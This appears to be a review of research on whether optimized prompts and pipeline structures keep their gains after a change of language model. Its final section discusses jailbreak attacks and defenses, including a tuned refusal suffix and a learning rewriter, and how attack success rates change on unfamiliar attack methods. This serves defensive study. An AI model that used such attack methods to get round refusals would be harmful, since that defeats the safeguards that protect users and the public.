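About three quarters of the gain carried over on the first two tasks and none on the other two. One of the prompts for the first task includes an instruction to trace the program with the actual values, checking their types and the number of arguments, which is sound advice for any model even though it came from one model's mistakes.

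Faisal and colleagues found that borrowed prompts fixed 47.3% of the failures that only the target model had made and 21.3% of the failures that both models had made. We would expect the opposite if borrowed prompts worked by correcting mistakes that the two models share. But the shared failures probably involve harder questions. The models also answered each question only once, with some randomness, so a second attempt with the old prompt would have fixed some of the easier ones too.

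The borrowed prompts must also have turned many correct answers into wrong ones. The models had failed on about 35% of the questions, so fixing a fifth of those would add 7 points, but the net gain was 1.3 points.

Whether models make the same mistakes depends on the task. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), filters built to catch one model's invalid summaries worked well on other models, because leaking names was the most common error in all of them. Filters for descriptions of molecules and for MLIR, a format for compiler code, caught few of the other models' errors. A prompt that warns against leaking names would therefore be more likely to work on another model than a prompt based on one model's chemistry errors.

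### Demonstrations from the source model

DSPy's bootstrapping fills a prompt with a system's own successful runs, so the demonstrations carry the source model's style and its way of breaking up a problem. The best order for the demonstrations can also differ between models. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) recounts a 2022 study by Lu and co-authors that ranked different orders of the same examples by accuracy on two models, with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.05. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% on another.

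Later evidence on models of different sizes is mixed. *S2LPP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues) found that similar prompt templates work best for small and large models in question answering, consistently enough for a small model to be used to choose templates for a larger one. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) moved tuned coding prompts between sizes of Llama and Qwen models, and performance dropped sharply. General preferences about wording may carry over between sizes better than the details of a heavily tuned prompt.

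Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, investigated how much of a demonstration a model needs. They began with a handwritten example of 1,749 characters that shows how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. An algorithm cut pieces out of it and kept each cut only if the model's answers to two test inquiries stayed the same. Six models took part, and on average the algorithm removed 65% of the text. The researchers then gave each shortened example to the other five models and measured how closely their answers matched the expected ones. These are the results for four of the six, with the models' randomness turned off:

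| Model used to shorten the example | Tokens left | Average accuracy on the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29 | below 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 63 | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90 | 96.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 153 | 88.8% |

In a second run with some randomness, the algorithm left 97 tokens for Qwen2.5 32B, and accuracy on the other models rose from 0% to 93.4%. The shortest versions probably lacked text that one model could do without but others needed. The study used only one example and two inquiries, and the longest version wasn't the best, so it doesn't establish a safe length. But it suggests that compressing a prompt, as optimizers such as GRACE do to remove narrow rules, may make it work worse on new models even if it works better on new inputs.

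A model didn't always do best with the example it had shortened itself. Qwen2.5 72B scored 90.8% with its own version and 100% with those from three other models. But all the versions came from the same handwritten text, so the study doesn't test whether a model does better with demonstrations it wrote itself.

### Knowledge about the task

The chess prompt that Lesort and colleagues tuned on Jev helped all seven other models, so it may well contain knowledge that is useful across models. The explanation of the second search in the HotpotQA prompts may well be useful across models too.

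*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method at Amazon based on this idea. The method divides a prompt into the meaning of the task, the structure of the output and the conventions of a particular model's interface. When the model changes, the method keeps the first part word for word and searches for better versions of the other two.

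Venkataraman and colleagues used models to extract attributes such as color and screen size from product listings. Reusing the old prompt on five target models gave F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 75 to 78. Adapting the prompt's structure and interface added 0.5 to 1.5 points when the models received only text. The paper also reports larger gains, but those include the benefit of showing the models product images. The small loss from reusing the prompt fits the claim that task knowledge transfers. But Venkataraman and colleagues never tried changing the task knowledge in the prompt, so a different wording of it might have suited the new models better.

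A prompt's effect may depend on the model partly for reasons unrelated to the task. Vera Zúñiga started small models from random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the most likely next token, keeping only the last two as context. When he put the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents before that context, the share of runs that settled into repeating a single token rose from 21% to 98% on one model and fell from 56% to zero on another. The fragment had these opposite effects even though there was no answer or format to get right. He proposed five explanations, but each failed when he tested more models or texts. Random tokens are far from ordinary use, so the experiment can't predict task scores.

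### Keep, revert, tune again or translate

When the model changes, a developer can keep the tuned prompt, return to a plain one, tune again or translate the old prompt. The first two options require no new tuning, so it makes sense to score both on the new model before trying the other two.

Keeping the optimized prompt is reasonable if it clearly beats the plain one. The case for returning to the plain prompt is stronger when the new model already does what the old one needed the optimized prompt to do. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is increasingly common, because developers now train models to reason step by step and produce structured output without special prompting. They recommend testing again after every model update. A plain prompt is also cheaper to run. In Gaus and colleagues' experiments, the untuned reasoning prompt added 164 tokens to each request, while the optimized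 prompts added about 1,700.

Tuning again usually gives the best score, as the transfer experiments with GEPA and GRACE showed, but it costs the most for a single prompt. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) describes TRAS, an optimizer that starts from the old prompt instead of from scratch and looks for a similar one that produces fewer errors on the new model. Ordinary optimizers learn mainly from failures and can overwrite instructions that still work, so TRAS also collects feedback on what to preserve. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* instead focuses the tuning on examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

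### Translating prompts with PromptBridge

Translation aims to avoid a separate tuning run for every prompt. PromptBridge learns how prompts for one model should differ from prompts for another, then applies those differences to new tasks. Wang and colleagues tested it mainly on programming:

1. **Collect practice tasks.** They chose 54 programming tasks, separate from the benchmarks used for testing.
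2. **Tune for both models.** For each task, an optimizer tuned one prompt for the source model and one for the target. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts in response to scores and feedback.
3. **Describe the differences.** GPT-5 compared the pairs of prompts and summarized what had to change between the two models.
4. **Translate.** For a new task, GPT-5 received the source model's prompt and this summary, and wrote a version for the target. It saw no examples from the new task.

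The table shows average accuracy over five programming benchmarks after a switch from GPT-4o. The last row shows the accuracy when the optimizer from step 2 tunes directly on the target model, using 50 questions from each benchmark.

| Prompt | o3 | o4-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's prompt, unchanged | 63.5 | 65.1 | 37.2 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5 without the summary | 62.7 | 67.8 | 40.6 |
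| Translated by PromptBridge | 69.0 | 70.7 | 42.6 |
| Tuned again on the target | 69.8 | 68.0 | not reported |

Translation beat the unchanged prompt on every benchmark with every target model, by more than 5 points on average. It also did about as well as tuning again, without using any benchmark questions. In the second row, GPT-5 rewrote the prompts without information about how the models differ. This control matters because a model that strong might improve the prompts anyway. The summary added 2 to 6 points over this simple rewrite. On o3, most of that advantage came from one benchmark, CodeContests, where the simple rewrite did very badly.

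These results don't show how much of a *tuned* prompt's gain remains after a change of model. Wang and colleagues say that the unchanged GPT-4o prompt in these tests can also be viewed as a default prompt, so the gains may partly come from replacing a weak starting point. The practice tasks were also similar to the test tasks. Outside programming, the researchers tried travel planning on o3, but whichever prompt they used, only one to four of 180 plans met all the requirements, too few for a useful comparison.

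The benefit was smaller in a four-module system. When all four modules switched from GPT-4o to Llama, translation raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 87.6% to 87.8%. When only the planning module switched, translation lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%. A module's prompt has to work with the other modules, which the summary doesn't cover.

PromptBridge still requires tuning, but does it beforehand. Preparing one pair of models takes 108 tuning runs, two for each practice task. That could be worthwhile for a company with hundreds of similar prompts, but a developer with one prompt would do better to tune it again.

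### Dropbox's relevance judge

Dropbox faced this choice with a judge model that rates how relevant a document is to a search query, from 1 to 5. The company measures the judge's error as the average squared difference from human ratings, scaled to run from 0 to 100. Wang and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, report that the judge worked well on OpenAI's o3 but cost too much to run at scale. Its prompt did worse on gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open model, so the team tuned it again with GEPA, using feedback that included the human raters' explanations.

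The error on gpt-oss-120b fell from 8.83 with the handwritten prompt to 4.86 with the tuned one. Adapting the judge to a new model took one to two days instead of one to two weeks, and the cheaper model let Dropbox label 10 to 100 times as much data for the same money.

In a separate test, Dropbox used MIPROv2 to adapt the judge to gemma-3-12b, a much smaller model. Malformed responses fell from 358 of 856 (42%) to 9 (about 1%), and the error fell from 46.88 to 17.26. The new prompt seems to have corrected a default or a formatting weakness, because Dropbox counts a malformed response as completely wrong. If that means an error of 100, the drop in malformed responses accounts for the whole improvement, and the average error on valid responses rose from about 9 to 16. That rise doesn't prove that the ratings got worse, because the second average includes many responses that were unreadable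 under the old prompt. Dropbox concluded that the model was too weak for its most demanding uses.

The case shows that retuning a prompt can be practical, but it leaves out several comparisons. Wang and Meyerzon don't report a separate test set, so overfitting could have inflated some of the improvement on gpt-oss-120b. Early tuned prompts did copy usernames and phrases from the examples until the team forbade it. Wang and Meyerzon also don't report how a plain prompt scored on the new model, though it might have recovered part of the loss. Nor do they give a score for the o3 judge, so readers can't tell whether the cheaper judge matched it. The reduction in time is based on the team's own comparison with its earlier manual work, and it depends on having the human ratings and the metric ready.

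Dropbox was more cautious in tuning the o3 judge, which was still in use. People wrote short explanations of the judge's mistakes, and the team turned these into single-line rules, such as lowering the rating of documents more than a year old unless they are clearly evergreen. DSPy could choose and combine these rules but couldn't rewrite the rest of the prompt. This limits the gain but makes a regression easier to trace to a particular rule.

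## Does tuning the structure of a pipeline hold up better than tuning its prompts?

Some optimizers tune a pipeline's structure as well as its prompts, and structure may depend less on one model's behavior than prompts do. A related kind of search keeps the modules and their connections fixed and chooses which model to use for each module.

### How AFlow searches for a structure

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, treat a pipeline, which they call a workflow, as a short program. Their optimizer can edit the prompts, the code that connects the modules, and the choice of ready-made building blocks called operators, such as "review and revise" or a vote among several answers. The model stays fixed. The search works as follows:

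1. Set aside a random 20% of the dataset for the search and keep the rest for testing. Run a blank one-module workflow five times on the search examples and keep the examples whose scores vary most.
2. Pick a workflow to edit from among the blank one and the best so far. Higher scores make a workflow more likely to be picked, but each has some chance.
3. Give a language model the workflow's code, its answers, the expected answers and a record of which earlier edits to it helped. The model makes one change, such as adding an operator or rewriting a prompt.
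4. Run the new workflow five times on the search examples, average the scores and record whether the change helped.
5. Repeat from step 2 for up to 20 rounds, then return the workflow with the highest score.

AFlow can rewrite prompts in step 3, so its gains aren't due to structure alone. It also gives the language model the expected answers to the same examples it uses to rank workflows, whereas GEPA uses separate examples for feedback and selection.

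*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced a freer search, usually called ADAS. In each of 25 to 30 rounds, a language model reads an archive of all earlier programs and their scores, then writes a new program.

### Two opposing expectations

A structure such as "draft, check, revise" contains no advice about one model's typical mistakes, so it might keep its gains on a new model better than a page of instructions would. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) offers some support. Its system, SWIFT, shows a language model example workflows from other tasks and has it write a new one in a single pass. SWIFT kept over 93% of its average performance when random strings replaced all the operator names, so the layout of the examples seems to matter more than the words. But a system can keep 93% of its score and still lose most of its gain over an untuned call.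 In the main AFlow experiments, for example, a single untuned call averaged 72.8, which is already 91% of the tuned workflows' average of 80.3.

Tuning structure might instead hold up worse, because a larger search space offers more ways to fit the development set. The chance of picking a candidate that scored well by luck depends on how many candidates the optimizer tries, not on how many it could write, and AFlow tries only about 20. However, code can contain narrow rules just as prompts can, and the search sets are often small. For example, 20% of HumanEval is 33 problems.

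### Running a discovered workflow elsewhere

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues searched for a HumanEval workflow once with GPT-4o mini and once with DeepSeek-V2.5, then ran both workflows on four models. The scores are percentages of the 131 test problems solved, averaged over three runs. The vote is self-consistency, a standard method that samples five answers from one prompt and takes the most consistent one.

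| Model running the workflow | Single call | Vote among five answers | Workflow found with GPT-4o mini | Workflow found with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 90.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.8 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 94.7 |

The table's six transfers to a new model gained an average of 3.6 points over a single call, but only 1.5 points, or two problems, over the vote. On GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek's workflow solved one problem fewer than the vote and five fewer than GPT-4o mini's own workflow. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues concluded that different models need different workflows to perform best.

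Hu and colleagues tested transfer on ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in colored grids. They took the three best programs found with GPT-3.5 and ran them on three other models:

| Program | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed program for each model | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
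| Hierarchical Committee | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

The program that did best on GPT-3.5 did worst of the three on every other model, and on both Claude models it scored slightly below the best hand-designed program. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 is poor at judging its own answers and needs elaborate feedback, while stronger models do better with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision. A structure can therefore compensate for one model's weakness, just as a prompt can. The researchers also chose the three programs by their accuracy on the same 60 test puzzles, so the scores are somewhat too high.

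The programs transferred best between similar tasks. Those found on MGSM, the multilingual school mathematics set, scored 64.5 to 69.5 on GSM8K, against 43.6 for the best hand-designed program. On DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, they beat the best hand-designed program by 5 to 6 points, while programs found on DROP itself beat it by 13.6. On MMLU they had no clear benefit.

The choice of baseline matters in all these tests. *Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement* (2025) reports that a workflow tuned on GPT-4o mini also helped Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, but it compares the workflow only with those models used alone. A workflow that makes several calls may beat a single call on almost any model simply because it uses more computation.

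### Replications against simple baselines

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) repeated the ADAS search three times on each of four benchmarks. The discovered programs averaged 52.2 on the test sets, 3.2 points more than the best program from a hand-written library. In the original experiments on the same benchmarks, the average lead over the best hand-designed program was 8.7 points.

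In another version, the language model saw only the hand-written programs and none of its own earlier designs. This version averaged 55.9, so drafting programs independently and keeping the best worked better than learning from the whole archive. The extra cost of designing and running a program paid off on only two benchmarks, after about 15,000 questions.

On MMLU, the chosen programs scored 75 to 77 on the development set and 66 to 68 on the test set. If 30 equally good programs made independent errors, picking the one that scored best on 128 questions would inflate its score by about 8 points, most of this gap. But there was almost no gap on DROP with the same number of questions, so harder test questions may explain part of the gap on MMLU.

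Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six structural methods with a vote among five answers. They gave AFlow 32 examples for the search on most benchmarks. These are the results with GPT-5, with AFlow's costs including the search:

| Benchmark | Single call | Vote | AFlow | Cost of vote | Cost of AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 87.1 | 87.4 | 84.1 | $46 | $275 |
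| HLE-Maths (advanced mathematics) | 29.9 | 33.9 | 32.7 | $116 | $785 |
| SWE-Bench Lite (software bugs) | 43.9 | 57.1 | 39.1 | $286 | $998 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 83.3 | 83.9 | 75.8 | $67 | $190 |
| SMFR (investment records) | 48.5 | 57.0 | 56.9 | $478 | $901 |

Across four models, AFlow scored below the vote in 16 of 18 comparisons, although it cost more. Jwalapuram and colleagues inspected 14 workflows and found that seven only ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. Four of those seven did worse than the ordinary vote. However, two choices favored the vote. The published baseline scores are the best from several sets of runs, and AFlow had only three operators, which did not include its original operator for testing code.

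A good structure can still help a great deal, but even an excellent one may be worth little after a switch to a weaker model. SMFR questions are about which investor could have reached a profit target first or last, given long tables of share prices. Jwalapuram and colleagues built a pipeline by hand in which separate modules parse the question, extract prices and calculate, while ordinary code coordinates them. It raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 at about the same cost as the vote. The same pipeline raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, because that model kept making retrieval and calculation errors.

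AFlow does better on older benchmarks. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reran it with GPT-4o mini on the original paper's benchmarks. AFlow beat the best simple method on each by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 4.2 in the original paper. Its workflows cost 28% more to run than the vote, not counting the search. When one model worked through all the steps of each AFlow workflow in a single conversation, the average score fell only from 78.9 to 77.7. Most of the benefit therefore came from the sequence of instructions, not from keeping the modules separate.

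Other comparisons are also mixed. In *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), ADAS scored an average of 0.6 points higher than a hand-designed debate between models, and AFlow scored 1.1 points lower. The largest gains appear in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), which ran AFlow on 26 kinds of puzzle. On navigation puzzles, workflows built from smaller GPT-5.4 models averaged 89%, while one call to the full GPT-5.4 scored 10%. The costs weren't equal because the single model had only one attempt, but a vote among repeated attempts would probably not help much when most answers are wrong.

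*Multi-Agent Design* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt tuning with added structure, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. On mathematics problems, tuning one module's prompt gave more accuracy per token than adding votes, revision or debate with default prompts. On HotpotQA, debate added 3%, and the other structures gave no gain or made results worse.

None of these studies tuned prompts and structure separately on one model and then compared how much of each gain carried over to another. The existing results show no clear advantage for tuning structure. Discovered workflows often beat a single call on a new model, but a simple vote can provide much of the same benefit.

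### Choosing a model for each module

In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts and connections fixed and searched only for the best model for each module. With 10 models and six modules, there are a million possible assignments. For each training question, their optimizer, LLMSelector, goes through the modules one at a time. It tries every model in that module while the others stay the same, uses a separate language model to judge how well the module did its part, and keeps the best-rated model. The final assignment is the one selected for the most questions.

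On four established benchmarks, the mixed assignments scored 5 to 9 points more than using the best single model throughout. They also scored 2 to 13 points more than prompts tuned by MIPROv2, but MIPROv2 could use only GPT-4o. Mixing models didn't help in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, where AFlow workflows that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 79.5, about the same as the 79.6 for Haiku alone.

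Chen, Davis and colleagues proved that LLMSelector finds the best assignment of models to modules for the training questions if the ranking of models for one module doesn't depend on the models used elsewhere, and improving one module never hurts another. The first condition can fail when models are ranked by the pipeline's final score, as the paper shows with an artificial task in which one module finds an arithmetic question in a long table and another solves it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the right question but solved it wrongly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro solved questions correctly but often picked the wrong one. No model scored above 30% when it did both jobs, but Claude followed by Gemini scored 100%.

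A search that changed one model at a time, using only the final score as feedback, got stuck with GPT-4o mini in both modules. Putting Claude in the first module brought no visible gain unless Gemini was in the second.

### Do the modules' prompts interact?

Two modules' prompts interact if the effect of changing one depends on the other. If a new query-writing prompt adds 5 points with either of two answering prompts, the prompts don't interact, and a developer can tune each module separately. If it adds 5 points with one answering prompt but loses 15 with the other, the developer has to tune the two modules together.

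Zhang, Wang and colleagues, whose coin-flip result concerned single prompts, measured this in a separate study of two-module pipelines. The first module processes the input, and the second uses its response to write the final output. They wrote ten prompts for each module and ran all 100 combinations on 30 examples, for three tasks and two models. They then used an analysis of variance to divide the differences in score into five parts: the difficulty of each question, the average effect of the first module's prompt, the average effect of the second module's prompt, the extra effect of particular pairs, and unexplained noise.

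| Model and task | Question | First prompt | Second prompt | Interaction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 91.3% | 0.05% | 0.37% | 0.18% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, XSum | 80.3% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.49% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MBPP (programming) | 19.3% | 0.60% | 0.59% | 2.15% | 77.4% |
| Nova Lite, HotpotQA | 75.1% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.51% | 24.2% |
| Nova Lite, XSum | 58.4% | 0.77% | 0.22% | 0.87% | 39.7% |
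| Nova Lite, MBPP | 39.9% | 0.45% | 0.16% | 1.50% | 58.0% |

The interaction between the two prompts was never significant (p > 0.52 in every case). It often accounts for a larger share of the variance than either prompt does, but with 100 pairs, chance alone creates many small apparent effects. For Haiku on MBPP, noise without any real interaction would produce a share of about 2.2%, almost exactly what was measured. The best pair also beat the combination of the two individually best prompts by at most 3.3 points, or one question in 30.

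These results support tuning modules separately in simple pipelines, but 30 examples can't rule out small interactions. If answers are right or wrong, the noise has a standard deviation of 40 points, and the true interaction effects are typically about 3 points, the test would miss them about two times in three for any one model and task. Since none of the six results showed a sign of interaction, effects of that size are unlikely to be present in every case, but one task could still have them.

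The ten prompts were also ready-made alternatives, whereas an optimizer can gradually fit one module's prompt to another's output. Zhang, Wang and colleagues expect stronger interactions in pipelines with three or more modules, feedback loops, shared memory or strict data formats, but they tested none of these.

*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) suggests that longer pipelines can be more fragile. Its four-stage pipelines for mathematics problems lost accuracy when information disappeared between stages. Rewriting one stage's instruction changed the accuracy loss for Gemma 3 12B from 4.5 to 36.5 points. Where a single call clearly beat the pipeline, showing the original problem again to a later stage typically recovered 63% of the difference. The damage from one stage's wording therefore depends on what the next stage receives.

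### Replacing the model in one module

If modules interact, replacing one module's model can invalidate the prompts tuned for the others. In the HotpotQA system, GEPA's tuned query-writing prompt includes an instruction to look for broader topics in a summary that another module writes. If a new summarizing model leaves those topics out, the instruction stops working, even though the query-writing module and its model are unchanged. The earlier PromptBridge test may be an example, since accuracy fell when only the planning module switched to a new model with a translated prompt.

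Correcting one module of a pipeline can also change how later modules behave. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026), researchers corrected the first module of a four-module customer service pipeline and expected the planning module after it to stay almost the same, with a similarity score above 0.95. The score was 0.886, so the planner changed more than they expected, though not necessarily for the worse.

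*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), which trains the roles in a workflow, reports a more encouraging result. A trained role kept its gain when the other roles ran on a model of a different size from the same family. Training three roles separately raised accuracy by 2.8, 0.9 and 0.9 points, and training them together raised it by 5.0, slightly more than the sum. But the model that ran the finished workflow still limited the result, however good the workflow was.

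Switching models can also change which module is worth tuning. In the study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the second module's prompt had a clear effect on HotpotQA with Claude Haiku, but neither module's prompt did with Nova Lite. On XSum, the first module's prompt mattered only with Nova Lite. A developer who replaces any module's model should therefore retest the prompts of the unchanged modules too.

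## Do safety gains from tuned prompts survive?

Developers also tune prompts to protect private details or to make a model refuse harmful requests. The safety gains, like other gains from tuning, can shrink on new inputs or new models. An ordinary held-out test may miss the loss because its metric may mix safety with helpfulness, and because people who want harmful answers change their requests when a defense stops them.

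### PAPILLON and the PUPA benchmark

PAPILLON is a compound system for people who want help from a powerful online model without revealing personal details to its provider. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, describe three steps:

1. A small model that the user trusts rewrites the request without the personal details.
2. The online model answers the rewritten request.
3. The small model uses that answer and the original request to write the final reply.

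PUPA, the benchmark for this task, contains 901 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Most concern job or visa applications, company finances or emails, and each contains about three personal details. The score for one request is

(quality + (1 − leakage)) / 2.

Leakage is the share of the listed personal details that appear in the rewritten request. A judge model compares the new reply with the one that ChatGPT or GPT-4 originally gave to the full request, once in each order. Quality is 1 if the new reply is better or tied, and 0 if it is worse. Contradictory verdicts count as a tie. DSPy's tutorial on PAPILLON uses this formula. Li and colleagues' own tuning metric also rewarded well-formed requests.

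Chen tuned the system with several optimizers in an audit, as did Agrawal and colleagues in the original GEPA paper. The table shows test scores from both studies. The GEPA paper's test set had 221 requests.

| Optimizer | GPT-4.1 Mini, audit | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA paper | Qwen3-8B, audit | Qwen3-8B, GEPA paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 80.8 | 78.6 | 81.6 | 80.8 |
| MIPROv2 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 |
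| MIPROv2 without demonstrations | – | 91.9 | – | – |
| TextGrad | – | 85.7 | – | – |
| GEPA | 90.1 | 94.5 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| GEPA with Merge | 93.5 | 96.5 | 84.8 | 86.3 |
| Generate-and-select | 94.1 | – | 90.0 | – |

Most of the optimizers raised scores on held-out data, but MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 3 points in the audit. Trace, another optimizer in the GEPA paper, lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 78.6 to 74.2. MIPROv2 did much better when it was limited to writing instructions, so a general rule about which details to remove may help more here than worked examples. In DSPy's tutorial, a single rewrite by GEPA raised a smaller model's test score from 76.5 to 86.1.

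Generate-and-select scored 4 points higher than GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini. Chen attributes this lead to narrow exceptions in GEPA's prompts, which GEPA had derived from particular runs and which did not suit the test requests. GEPA's prompts totaled 6,074 characters, while those from generate-and-select totaled 1,459 and stated one general rule for removing details. The explanation is plausible, but Chen did not test it by deleting the exceptions. GEPA also scored 4 points higher in its own paper than in the audit, so the difference between two runs of GEPA was as large as generate-and-select's lead.

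### Can the score rise while leakage does not fall?

The formula gives quality and privacy equal weight, so an optimizer can trade one for the other. For a request with three personal details, a passing reply adds 0.5 to the score and each leaked detail subtracts about 0.17. Leaking two of the details therefore still raises the score if it turns a failing reply into a passing one.

The scores in the table don't show whether this happened. A score of 94.1 is possible with any leakage from 0% to 11.8%, and a score of 80.8 with any leakage from 0% to 38.4%. The gain from generate-and-select could therefore come from a large drop in leakage, or from much better replies despite slightly more leakage.

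Li and colleagues published the two parts separately. They tuned PAPILLON with MIPROv2 for six local models, always with GPT-4o mini as the online model, and tested it on 237 requests that the optimizer had not used. The last column applies the formula above to their results:

| Local model | Quality | Leakage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.2 → 58.0 | 27.8 → 39.3 | 56.7 → 59.4 |
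| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.3 → 60.9 | 23.8 → 24.9 | 66.8 → 68.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8 → 79.3 | 30.9 → 21.2 | 70.5 → 79.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 → 85.5 | 17.4 → 7.5 | 77.2 → 89.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7 → 77.6 | 36.9 → 11.9 | 69.4 → 82.9 |
| Mistral Small | 85.3 → 85.3 | 30.3 → 27.4 | 77.5 → 79.0 |

The combined score rose for all six models, but leakage also rose for two of them. The 1.1-point increase for Llama 3.2 3B could be due to chance, but the increase for Llama 3.2 1B, from 27.8% to 39.3%, is probably too large for that. A developer who looked only at the combined score would have switched to a prompt that leaked more information about users.

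Li and colleagues also ran Llama 3.1 8B by itself on the full requests, and its quality was 81.5. This setup sends nothing to the online model, so its leakage is zero, and by the same arithmetic its combined score would be about 90.8, higher than the 89.0 of the best tuned PAPILLON system. By this metric, the user would do slightly better never to consult the online model. A user who cares more about quality might still prefer PAPILLON, since a single average doesn't reflect everyone's priorities.

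The metric also leaves out some private information, because it covers only details that a model could find and mark in the text, such as names and companies. Li and colleagues note that medical conditions and sexual preferences are harder to extract. A tuned prompt could remove every listed name and still pass on a description that identifies the user.

### Tuning a prompt to refuse harmful requests

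Other researchers tune text that accompanies every request to make a model more likely to refuse harmful ones. They test it with attacks, which are requests reworded to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give. People write some attacks, language models write others, and search programs generate the rest. A safety gain is a drop in the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that produce a harmful answer.

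Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, introduced a method known as RPO. It tunes a suffix of 20 tokens, which the developer adds after the user's request. The goal is to

minimize over s: max L(s, a), for every attack a in a given set,

where s is the suffix and the loss L is low when the model is likely to refuse. At intervals, the optimizer finds the attack method that currently works best against the suffix. It then replaces tokens in the suffix to make refusal more likely. TARE uses the same worst-case idea with paraphrases in place of attacks.

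Zhou and colleagues tuned the suffix on Llama 2 7B with 25 harmful instructions and three attack methods. They tested it against the same three methods on 100 other harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The suffix worked well on several models it wasn't tuned on. The success rate of model-written attacks fell from 50% to 6% on GPT-4, from 76% to 6% on GPT-3.5 and from 82% to 16% on Vicuna 13B, an open model with little safety training. Handwritten attacks still succeeded on Vicuna 70% of the time, down from 79%. Having another model rephrase each request reduced that rate to 15%.

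#### Attack methods left out of tuning

HarmBench, a second benchmark, is a harder test because it has more kinds of harmful request and because four of the six attack methods that Zhou and colleagues took from it were not used in tuning. The table shows attack success rates without and with the suffix, averaged separately for the two methods used in tuning and the four new ones.

| Model | Methods used in tuning | Methods left out |
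|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 58 → 25 | 43 → 32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7 → 5.9 | 4.2 → 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.5 → 19.4 | 21.1 → 18.0 |
| GPT-4 | 28.1 → 20.1 | 14.8 → 13.5 |

The suffix reduced every average, but by much less for unfamiliar methods. On GPT-4, it cut the average by 8 points for the familiar methods and by just over 1 point for the unfamiliar ones.

The size of the gain also seems to depend on the requests. With the same model-written attack method on GPT-4, the suffix cut the attack success rate by 44 points on JailbreakBench but by only 2.6 points on HarmBench, from 33.8% to 31.2%. HarmBench includes requests about copyright infringement and requests that refer to supplied background material, which the tuning instructions did not cover. The two benchmarks also differ in how attacks are produced and judged, so the kind of request may not explain the whole difference.

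Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, took a different approach. They trained a small model to rewrite each incoming request before the main model receives it. The rewriter keeps learning during use: when the main model refuses a request, an update makes refusal of similar requests more likely. For every test, Kaneko and colleagues left the attack method in question out of the initial training. These are average success rates over four or five methods, as judged by Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text:

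| Main model | No defense | Rewriter without further learning | Rewriter that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94% | 55% | 32% |

The middle column is closest to an ordinary held-out result, because the rewriter is fixed before the test. In the last column, the rewriter learns from the test requests as they arrive. This fairly reflects how the system would work in use, but it tests the whole learning process instead of one finished defense. Even with this learning, about three in ten attacks succeeded. All the attack methods in the table also belong to one family, which makes repeated attempts and learns from the responses, so leaving one out is an easier test than facing a new kind of attack.

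### The cost to harmless requests

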